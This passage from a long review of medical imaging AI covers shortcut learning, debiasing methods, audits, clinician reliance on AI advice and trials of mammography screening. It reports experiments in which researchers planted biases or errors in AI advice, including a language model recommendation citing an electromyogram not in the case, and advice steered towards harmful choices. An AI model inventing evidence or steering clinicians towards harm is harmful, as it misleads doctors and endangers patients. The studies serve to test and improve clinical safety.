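Kina and Petersen report that their methods beat all the alternatives by large margins in two sets of experiments on chest drains. The simple form above requires someone to know whether each new patient has a drain. The correction also can't help if the classifier learned nothing about the lungs. Kina and Petersen add that removal methods are very sensitive to settings such as the strength of a penalty, so a comparison can favour whichever method its researchers tuned most carefully.

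OSCAR tested dimming the parts of the image linked to sex while the model was running. On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75%. On chest X-rays, it rose from 26% to 30% for one network and fell from 35% to 33% for another. The paper suggests that the method works less well on X-rays because fluid does not always appear in the same place.

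Fel and colleagues kept RAD-DINO fixed and trained a simple classifier on top of it. They penalized the classifier if its output changed with the suspicious features their agent had found. In the 1,152 training X-rays, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. Without the penalty, accuracy in the worst group was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same classifier trained on balanced data. The penalty raised accuracy in that group to at least 56.0% in several versions of the experiment.

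That is encouraging, because rebalancing could not have helped with such a training set. But each test group had only 25 patients, so an accuracy of 56% has a 95% confidence interval from about 37% to 73%. The method also relied on drain labels. The researchers used them to choose the 600 X-rays from which they worked out what to penalise, and again to tune the settings, although the agent never saw the labels.

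### Training on edited X-rays

Cooke and colleagues also used RoentMod to train a new classifier. They combined 65,315 real X-rays from the NIH with 136,000 artificial ones, using RoentGen to generate normal chest X-rays and RoentMod to add one disease at a time. A classifier that sees the same chest with and without a hernia can't use general signs of severe illness to tell the two images apart.

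They put the gain in AUC at 3 to 19% in internal testing and at 1 to 11% for five of six diseases in external testing. They count MIMIC-CXR as internal because RoentGen learned from it. Their published AUCs are as follows, with an existing model trained only on real NIH X-rays first and the new model second:

| Disease | NIH | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907, 0.950 | 0.756, 0.809 | 0.734, 0.798 | 0.890, 0.907 |
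| Oedema | 0.766, 0.901 | 0.682, 0.760 | 0.702, 0.762 | 0.762, 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862, 0.909 | 0.813, 0.881 | 0.822, 0.851 | 0.832, 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678, 0.746 | 0.521, 0.541 | 0.525, 0.549 | 0.664, 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820, 0.922 | 0.660, 0.881 | not recorded | 0.784, 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810, 0.854 | 0.617, 0.606 | 0.565, 0.578 | 0.841, 0.833 |

The external range matches the PadChest column, where performance on lung mass got slightly worse. The internal range is harder to reproduce. The gains are 4 to 14 points on the NIH images, and the changes on MIMIC-CXR range from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 22.

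Nearly all the figures improved, but removing shortcuts may not be the only reason. Another group trained the older model, using its own settings. The artificial images also reflect some of what RoentGen learned from MIMIC-CXR, so the new model indirectly had more data. More data helps, since Ark+, which was trained on much larger collections, beat the new model on five of the six diseases in PadChest.

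Cooke and colleagues repeated their stress test on the new model and found that most of the unwanted rises were gone. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because RoentMod made both the training and test images, so a model could pass by learning how RoentMod draws a disease. Edits from a different program would be a better test.

The training also created a small problem. Because the editor added one disease at a time, the model tended to score other diseases too low when one was present. Very ill patients often have several diseases, so a hospital would want to check that such a model still detects the others. The researchers suggest adding more than one disease to some images, or recalibrating the model.

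### What no audit can certify

No audit can show that a model is free of shortcuts. A group comparison covers only recorded cues, and a feature search covers only cues that a person or an agent can recognise. Müller and Berens warn that controlling one shortcut does not rule out others, and a model may switch cues, as the knee X-ray models did. Developers therefore have to repeat the full audit on the new model after removing a shortcut.

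An audit can miss a cue even when the auditor has named it. In the glaucoma experiment by Sourget and colleagues, comparing accuracy on different parts of the photograph did not reveal that the models could use the size of the optic disc. Fel and colleagues found a similar problem in a network trained on bird photographs. After they removed information about the background from the network's internal numbers at one layer, simple probes could barely detect it there, but a more flexible probe still could, and later layers made it easy to read again.

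The number of patients tested also limits what an auditor can conclude. If a model detects the collapsed lung in all 100 test patients without drains, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate for such patients is still about 3%. To show with the same confidence that the model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, an auditor would need to test about 3,000 such patients and find no misses.

An audit of the model alone also cannot settle whether an unfamiliar pattern is a shortcut or a sign of disease that medicine has not recognised. The dermatologists could report that the systems responded to the surrounding skin, but not whether that skin predicts melanoma in the patients who will use the systems. Finding out would require following patients over time, at more than one hospital, to see whether those with the pattern develop the disease more often.

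## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

Clinicians often don't notice, even when the screen shows that the AI relied on something irrelevant. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with planted shortcuts. The researchers showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply the blood with enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide from it. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause.

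The clinicians did the first two cases alone and the next six with an AI that scored each disease from 0 to 100. An ordinary model produced the scores for three of those six cases, and one of the scores was biased in each of the other three. The trial's registration, which BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* reproduces, lists three biases. One model always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, another for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, and the third for COPD if the researchers had applied an image filter to the X-ray.

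About half of the clinicians also saw a Grad-CAM heat map whenever a score was above 50. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heat map from a patient who did not have pneumonia. The researchers had trained that model to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia score, so the map highlights signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. Co-author Michael Sjoding told Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that the map for heart failure highlighted body fat.

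Without AI, the clinicians made 73.0% of the judgements correctly. The AI changed their accuracy as follows, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may not have helped.

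The 11.3-point drop may understate the effect of the biased scores, because the study measured accuracy across all judgements and only one of the three scores in each case was biased. If the clinicians judged the other two diseases as accurately as before, their accuracy on the disease with the biased score fell by about 34 points.

Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have, according to The Hospitalist. The design made this likely, because the biased models could only raise a score. The experiment therefore did not test how clinicians respond when a shortcut makes a model miss a disease. For example, a model that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs could miss one that has no drain. The score would then be low, and the display used in this experiment would not have shown a heat map.

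### Why the heat maps did not help

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had meant the explanations to be obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the predictions. She said in the University of Michigan article that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. A clinician who sees a coloured patch over the collarbone has to work out that bones reveal age, that the model may be estimating age, and that it may be diagnosing every old patient with pneumonia.

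Clinicians also have some reason to disregard an odd heat map. In the study by Arun and colleagues, Grad-CAM heat maps located collapsed lungs no better than a fixed map that didn't use the patient's X-ray. A clinician used to such maps could dismiss a highlighted collarbone as ordinary imprecision and still trust the model's score.

The wrong predictions were also somewhat plausible, since pneumonia is more common in old people and obesity raises the risk of heart failure. The cases were hard enough that clinicians working alone got more than a quarter of the judgements wrong. The study does not separate these explanations. Radiologists, who know more about images, might have done better.

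Heat maps may add little even when the AI is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review also describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM, a heat map method, highly for trust and ease of understanding. Jabbour and colleagues used the same method, so high ratings don't guarantee that clinicians will use the maps to catch an error.

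Other studies are more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of those, these features made the AI easier to interpret or improved accuracy. In 22, some formats increased mental effort or led clinicians to rely on the AI too much. Some studies fall in both groups, and an explanation that helps when the AI is right could well do harm when it is wrong.

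### Wrong advice from language models

Advice from a language model comes with medical reasons, which a clinician can compare with the case. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial that tested whether physicians would make this comparison. The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

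In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Bihorac (2026) describes one of the errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It supported this with an electromyogram (a recording of the muscles' electrical activity) that was not in the case.

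The 44 physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning when some of the advice was flawed and 84.9% when all of it was sound. If the three flawed cases account for the whole difference, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. The errors were at least detectable, since a physician could have caught the invented test by looking for it in the case.

Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a larger study, a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians received AI advice on written cases of brain injury and other neurological emergencies. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, the physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two physicians detected the manipulation. But about half of the targeted decisions were not harmful, so many physicians must have avoided the bad choice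 without suspecting manipulation. Advice designed to mislead may also be more persuasive than an ordinary error.

### Do clinicians learn from what happens to their patients?

A clinician who misses an error at first might still discover it from patients' outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians recruited through an online survey platform. The task concerned treatment, not diagnosis. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

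At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
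| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The physicians gave the drug more often to patients whom the AI had labelled highly sensitive, and they still believed at the end that it worked better for those patients. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public.

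However, the evidence against the labels was weaker than it sounds. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 "less sensitive" ones. With so few patients, a statistician could not rule out a difference of up to about 28 points between the groups' recovery rates. The physicians' ratings differed by 18.5 points, which is within that range. As Vinas and colleagues acknowledge, deferring to a classification can be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing about the disease, and nobody had told the physicians that the AI was untested.

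In the second experiment, the evidence that the drug was useless was much stronger. The 60 patients were enough to rule out a benefit of more than about 23 points, yet the physicians gave the drug ratings of 47 and 68. AI did not necessarily cause that mistake. People tend to overrate a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the experiment had no comparison group without AI labels. Some physicians may also have rated the drug by the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70% in both experiments and close to the ratings for the "highly sensitive" group.

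The difference between the two groups of patients is the best measure of the AI's influence, and it persisted in both experiments. Following the labels also made the labels harder to disprove, because the physicians gave the drug to fewer "less sensitive" patients and so saw fewer of them recover on it.

Doctors in hospitals usually get worse feedback than this. If a model misses a collapsed lung, the doctor may send the patient home. The patient may then go to another hospital, and the first doctor may never find out about the error.

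### When clinicians reject correct advice

A clinician who ignores the AI avoids its errors but also loses its correct advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that reads a child's records, underlines behaviour relevant to autism and suggests whether the child meets the diagnostic criteria. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of them still in training, each decided whether to refer each of four children for an autism evaluation, using the tool for two of them. Their decisions were right 62.5% of the time when the tool was right and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong.

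The table below gives the number of correct decisions for each percentage. The last column shows how many decisions the tool itself got right, which clinicians would have matched by always following it.

| Clinicians | Tool right | Tool wrong | All decisions with the tool | Without the tool | Always following the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 | 13 of 22 | 15 of 22 | 16 of 22 |
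| In training | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 11 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| All | 20 of 32 | 4 of 10 | 24 of 42 | 28 of 42 | 32 of 42 |

Leroy and colleagues emphasise over-reliance, especially among the trainees, who were wrong every time the tool was. But the clinicians also went against correct advice in 12 decisions, compared with six in which they followed wrong advice. They would have done better by always following the tool, although its 76% accuracy here reflects the researchers' choice of cases, not its usual performance.

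Under-reliance causes more errors as a tool gets more accurate. If these clinicians responded the same way to a tool that was right 95% of the time, they would make about 36 errors in 100 decisions by rejecting correct advice and three by accepting wrong advice.

The study is too small to show how common either mistake is. Clinicians made only ten decisions with wrong advice, so the 95% confidence interval for the 40.0% runs from about 12% to 74%. The tool was wrong about only two children, whose cases may have been harder. For one of them, two of six clinicians were right with the tool and three of six without it. A cautious doctor might also refer a child they do not expect to have autism, and the study would have counted that as an error.

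The clinicians were no less confident when the tool was wrong. On a scale from 0 to 2, their confidence averaged 1.40 when it was wrong and 1.31 when it was right.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (October 2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated advice from AI as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted the AI's recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. If general distrust of AI made clinicians reject good advice, they should have followed it less often when they thought it came from a machine. In their first experiment, Vinas and colleagues found that neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this AI was predicted how often they gave the drug. The distrust that clinicians express in surveys may therefore have little effect on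 how they respond to a particular piece of advice.

Clinicians' familiarity with a problem may affect how readily they change their plans after seeing an AI's advice. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians planned each patient's care and then saw an AI's recommendations. They left 22.1% of their plans unchanged in cases typical of their own clinics, but 7.5% in cases usually handled by specialists. In the specialist cases, their adherence to evidence-based recommendations rose from 30.2% to 60.4%.

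Doctors have more to gain from AI outside their own field, so it makes sense to rely on it more there, but they are also less likely to spot its errors. Rejecting the AI's advice is not always a mistake, either. The language model could list every possible test and referral, whereas the physicians had to consider time, money and the patient's convenience. They often accepted only some of its recommendations.

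### What might help clinicians catch errors

Training is the most commonly proposed remedy. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, 20 hours of training did not prevent harm from flawed advice. It may still have reduced the harm, but every physician had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Leroy and colleagues cite a study of wound diagnosis in which certified training and experience as a physician made people less likely to agree with wrong AI advice, although some still did. Experienced clinicians have other advantages too, so that study is weak evidence that a short course on AI would help.

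Another proposal is for clinicians to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. A doctor who has written down "myasthenia gravis" can at least compare it with the AI's answer. The nine primary care physicians worked in this order and still changed most of their plans. No group saw the AI's recommendations first, so the study cannot show whether the order helped. The result also concerns adherence to good recommendations, so it is weak evidence of how well physicians who plan first resist bad ones.

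Showing the AI's uncertainty could help with doubtful cases. Leroy and colleagues cite evidence that it helps clinicians calibrate their trust, and they are adding it to their tool. Showing uncertainty is less promising against shortcuts, because a model can assign high confidence for the wrong reason. The biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment always gave high scores to the patients who triggered the bias, so displaying uncertainty based on those scores would have reassured the clinicians.

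Better explanations might also help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 118 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactual images understood the system better, trusted it more and were more satisfied than the others. But the participants were not experts, and greater trust is a benefit only if the system is reliable.

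A specific warning may work better than a general one. In the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, people doubted a flawed model most when they had been warned about shortcuts and saw an explanation that named the suspicious cue. For the model in Jabbour and colleagues' study, the equivalent would be a note beside the score that it runs too high in patients over 80. Clinicians could use that note without interpreting a heat map, but someone would have to find the shortcut first.

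### From written cases to clinical practice

All of these experiments with wrong advice used written cases. In a clinic, a doctor can examine the patient again, order another test or call a colleague, and has a stronger reason to be careful. But the doctor may also be tired or busy, and errors may be much rarer than in a study where half of the AI-assisted cases contain one. If the AI has been right for weeks, the doctor may stop checking. We can't tell from the experiments which of these differences matters most.

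Strong and colleagues found positive results in 76 of 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI. The measures varied too much to combine, and many of the studies took place in controlled settings. Only 36 of the 67 comparisons in diagnosis also reported how the AI did alone. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether clinicians would have done better by following the AI more often.

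AI can provide these benefits even when clinicians fail to notice its errors. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the ordinary model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. At those rates, an AI would improve average accuracy as long as fewer than one case in five triggered the bias. If the bias affected patients over 80, for example, they would get worse diagnoses than without AI, even though most patients would benefit.

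Trials in real care also fail to show how clinicians respond to AI errors if they report only an average. The higher cancer detection rate in the Swedish MASAI trial matters far more to patients than a score on written cases, but it doesn't show what radiologists did when the AI missed a cancer. Poor performance can also go unnoticed on the wards, as it did with the Epic Sepsis Model.

Short experiments also cannot measure loss of skill, which worries many clinicians. A study would have to test the same clinicians without AI before and after months of working with it, and compare them with colleagues who had not used it. Comparing clinicians with and without AI on a single day would not be enough, because a doctor can depend on a tool during a task and still be able to do the work alone. Trainees need separate study because they may never learn a skill if the tool does the work for them.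 The four wrong decisions by trainees in the autism study are consistent with that concern, but the trainees may have made them only because they were still learning to recognise autism.

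## Must a diagnosis be reached by clinical reasoning to be trusted?

Doctors already trust some treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Defenders of opaque AI often argue that doctors can likewise rely on a diagnostic system that is right often enough, even if they don't know how it reaches its answers.

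They can also point to cases in which medical reasoning misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that this was false. Researchers once expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial early because lung cancer and death were more common among people taking the supplements. A model that reasoned exactly as doctors do would have made the same mistakes.

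Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of this view that they call computational reliabilism. If a developer adds a second program to explain an opaque algorithm, the doctor needs some reason to believe that the explanation, such as a heat map or decision tree, describes the algorithm correctly. If the second program is also too complex to follow, the doctor is no better off than before. Durán and Jongsma therefore look for grounds for trust outside the algorithm, in evidence that its results are reliable.

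Durán and Jongsma think a model's reliability justifies believing its result, but that a doctor must think further before acting on it. For example, a model may correctly diagnose a slow-growing cancer in a frail patient who would be better off without treatment. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say the most prominent worry their critics share is about the merits of computational reliabilism.

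### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes a stricter position and, according to Durán and Jongsma, would exclude black boxes from sensitive fields such as medicine. The alternative is a model simple enough to read, such as a score that adds points for age, fever and low blood pressure.

A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows why this can matter. The most accurate version was a neural network, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the hospital's records because doctors usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the network to decide who could go home might have discharged patients who needed intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model because they could see and change the weight it gave to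 asthma.

This worked because asthma is a named entry in the record. An X-ray is a grid of pixels, so a readable model would need inputs such as "lung edge visible". Another network would probably have to supply them, and that network could be responding to the chest drain rather than the lung edge.

Giving up accuracy can also harm patients. If an opaque model finds 90 of 100 cancers and a readable one finds 85, using the readable model leaves five more patients undiagnosed. The readable model might still lead to better care if doctors catch more of its errors, but someone would have to test that for each system.

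Developers can also let the opaque model make the decision and add an explanation afterwards. As HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports, Babic and colleagues point out that such an explanation comes from a second, simpler function that approximates the opaque model's outputs.

A simple rule can closely match a model's outputs and still be the wrong explanation for them. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 X-rays, 100 show a collapsed lung, and 80 of those 100 patients have a drain. Nobody else has one. A model that detects only drains flags 80 images, while a rule that flags every visible lung edge might flag all 100. The two would then agree on 980 of the 1,000 images and disagree on the 20 from untreated patients with a collapsed lung. A developer could present the lung-edge rule as an explanation that is 98% accurate, although the model never used the lung edge.

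*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. That seems plausible if the approximation fails rarely and at random. But when a model relies on a shortcut, the approximation fails for a particular group of patients, and heat maps did little to protect clinicians from the biased models that Jabbour and colleagues tested.

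### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The trouble with relying on a good record is that a shortcut can be informative in one place and misleading in another. How much a sign should change a doctor's estimate depends on its likelihood ratio:

LR = P(sign | disease) / P(sign | no disease)

The doctor multiplies the odds of the disease by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of patients with the disease who have a finding divided by the share of patients without the disease who have it. In the test images that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. If 5% of the other patients had one too, a drain would multiply the odds of a collapsed lung by 16 (0.80 / 0.05), and the absence of a drain would cut them to about a fifth (0.20 / 0.95).

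Suppose that in an emergency department only 10% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, and 5% of the others do, as before. A drain should then only double the odds of a collapsed lung, and its absence should hardly change them (0.90 / 0.95). A model that had learned the first set of ratios would still divide the odds by five for every patient without a drain, including nearly all those with an untreated collapsed lung.

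A model's shortcut may depend on equipment and routines that the hospital can change without anyone thinking of it as a medical decision. Drugs also work better in some patients than in others, and people in trials often differ from those in the clinic, but a new scanner doesn't change how a drug acts on the patient's body.

Unlike a pill, the software also changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and the newer version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, the shares were 45.0% for version 1.7 and 44.5% for version 2.1. The Swedish MASAI trial used version 1.7, so its results are weaker evidence about the version a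 hospital would install today.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI detected 54.1% of cancers in 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, at a similar false alarm rate. Both figures are low partly because they include cancers that appeared later in the 39-month follow-up. The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without affecting patients' care. The data had shifted enough that they needed to reset the threshold for flagging a mammogram. The shift did not necessarily involve a shortcut, but a hospital relying on the earlier figures would have used the wrong threshold.

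### What a randomised trial can show

Supporters of reliability have a good answer to this, which is to test the system on the patients it is meant for and record their outcomes. A trial measures the effect of whatever the model relies on, identified or not. Suppose an emergency department randomly assigned patients to care with or without the collapsed-lung model. If the model's all-clear led doctors to send home people with untreated collapsed lungs, a large enough trial would detect the harm, even if nobody had thought about drains.

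MASAI is the largest such trial in cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned women at four Swedish sites to screening with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. This reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44% in an interim analysis.

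The earlier results showed that AI support found more cancers at screening. But screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm, so the final analysis counted interval cancers over the next two years. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, explains in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that researchers use this rate as a substitute for deaths from breast cancer, which take a long time to evaluate. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) give these results:

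| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but chance could easily explain the difference. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Yet ecancer presents the difference as a reduction that the AI caused. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI support was acceptably close to standard reading, which they defined as no more than 20% worse. AI support met that standard, since the upper limit of the interval was 18% worse.

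The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031), but part of it follows from how the researchers calculated it. They divided the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, while the number of interval cancers fell by only 11. Sensitivity would still have risen to about 78% if the number of interval cancers had not fallen. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found in a later screening round, and others might never have caused harm. Lång wants to follow the same women through further rounds, which should help to distinguish between these two groups.

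Gommers and colleagues showed that screening with AI worked about as well as the old method or better, and they didn't need to know what the AI relied on to show this. Screening is also a favourable setting, because most of the women have no diagnosis yet and their images contain few traces of treatment. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial tested AI as a helper, and Gommers says the trial does not support replacing radiologists.

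The MASAI trial's results may not hold in other settings. It took place in one country with one AI system, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. All the mammograms came from one type of machine, so the trial could not have shown whether the AI scores another manufacturer's images too high or too low. Such a problem is less likely because the developers had trained and tested the system on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries.

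MASAI also can't show whether the AI worked equally well for all ethnic groups, because the researchers did not collect data on ethnicity. Even if they had, a group that made up 5% of the women would have had only four or five interval cancers in each arm, too few to detect even a doubling of the rate.

### Signs that doctors cannot see

If hospitals accepted only the reasons that clinicians recognise, they would also lose useful information that clinicians can't see. The ScreenTrustMRI trial, also Swedish, used an AI program called AISmartDensity to score mammograms that radiologists had judged normal. Researchers then compared extra MRI scans with no extra scans in 1,315 women whom the program had rated as high-risk. They counted interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes as failures to catch cancer early. Hall (2026), in *Can AI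 Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate over the next 27 months was 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. If the groups were about the same size, that is roughly 17 women compared with three.

MRI reduced interval cancers by 19.4 per 1,000 women, so the rate without MRI must have been at least that high. That figure is about 11 times the rate in MASAI's standard group. The two trials differed in follow-up and perhaps in their patients, but a gap that wide means the program had selected women at much higher risk.

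Doctors already know that dense breast tissue raises the risk of cancer and makes tumours harder to see. In the earlier DENSE trial, researchers offered MRI to women with the densest breasts, and interval cancers fell by 4.1 per 1,000. AISmartDensity selected women with every level of density, so it must have used other information as well. ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20 to 30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. The program may have detected some small tumours that people had missed, along with signs that nobody knows.

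ScreenTrustMRI randomised which women got an MRI, not how they were chosen, so it doesn't directly compare AI selection with any other method. But MRI is a useful check on the AI because it examines the breast independently of the mammogram. If the AI had been responding to the make of the mammography machine, MRI would have found few extra cancers.

The same kind of check is possible for the heart. A doctor interviewed for The Star's *AI is making doctors answer a question* (2026) says that AI can find heart conditions from patterns in an ECG that cardiologists can't see. Diagnosing these conditions ordinarily requires an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Researchers can therefore check the AI's results by scanning patients with high and low AI scores. They need to include patients with low scores to find the cases the AI missed.

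Retinal scans are harder to interpret. The Hospitalist reports that AI can identify a person's age, sex and risk of heart attack and stroke from them, which no ophthalmologist can do. But age and sex themselves strongly predict heart attacks. A model could give a 75-year-old man a high score based only on his age and sex, which his doctor already knows. To rule this out, researchers could check whether, among people of the same age and sex, those with higher scores have more heart attacks. Badgeley and colleagues' hip fracture model failed a stricter test of this kind.

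Researchers can also test a model on old scans of people who later fell ill and of similar people who stayed healthy. A model that depends on chest drains should do badly on images from before the diagnosis, but one that detects an early change in breast tissue could still do well, because the change would be there years before anyone suspected cancer.

A cue could pass this test and still be a shortcut. If a hospital sends its high-risk patients to a particular scanner, the traces that scanner leaves in its images will predict disease years in advance. Testing the model at hospitals that assign patients to scanners differently would expose this. A pattern that still predicted the disease after all these checks would be useful even if nobody could say what it was, and researchers would have good reason to look for its cause.

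### The dispute over AI without doctors

In August 2026, *JAMA* published an article arguing that, in tasks that involve thinking rather than physical procedures, AI alone will probably give better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla. The article is an opinion piece, as *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) makes clear, although *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper* (Landymore, 2026) calls it a study. It reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment.

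Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the main evidence. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a trial, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

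The article also claims that adding a doctor to check the AI may make care worse. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that adding a person improved results when the person was better than the AI at the task and worsened them when the AI was better. Emanuel and his co-authors blame doctors' loss of skill and their tendency to override good advice. In the autism experiment by Leroy and colleagues, the clinicians would have done better by always following the tool.

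But AI alone can be more accurate on average even when doctors would do better for some patients. Suppose an AI correctly diagnoses 95% of 900 patients and 40% of another 100, who lack the cue it relies on. It gets 895 of the 1,000 right, while a doctor who is right 80% of the time in both groups gets 800. If the AI diagnosed the first group and the doctor the second, they would get 935 right. A hospital could divide the work this way only if an audit had identified the 100 patients.

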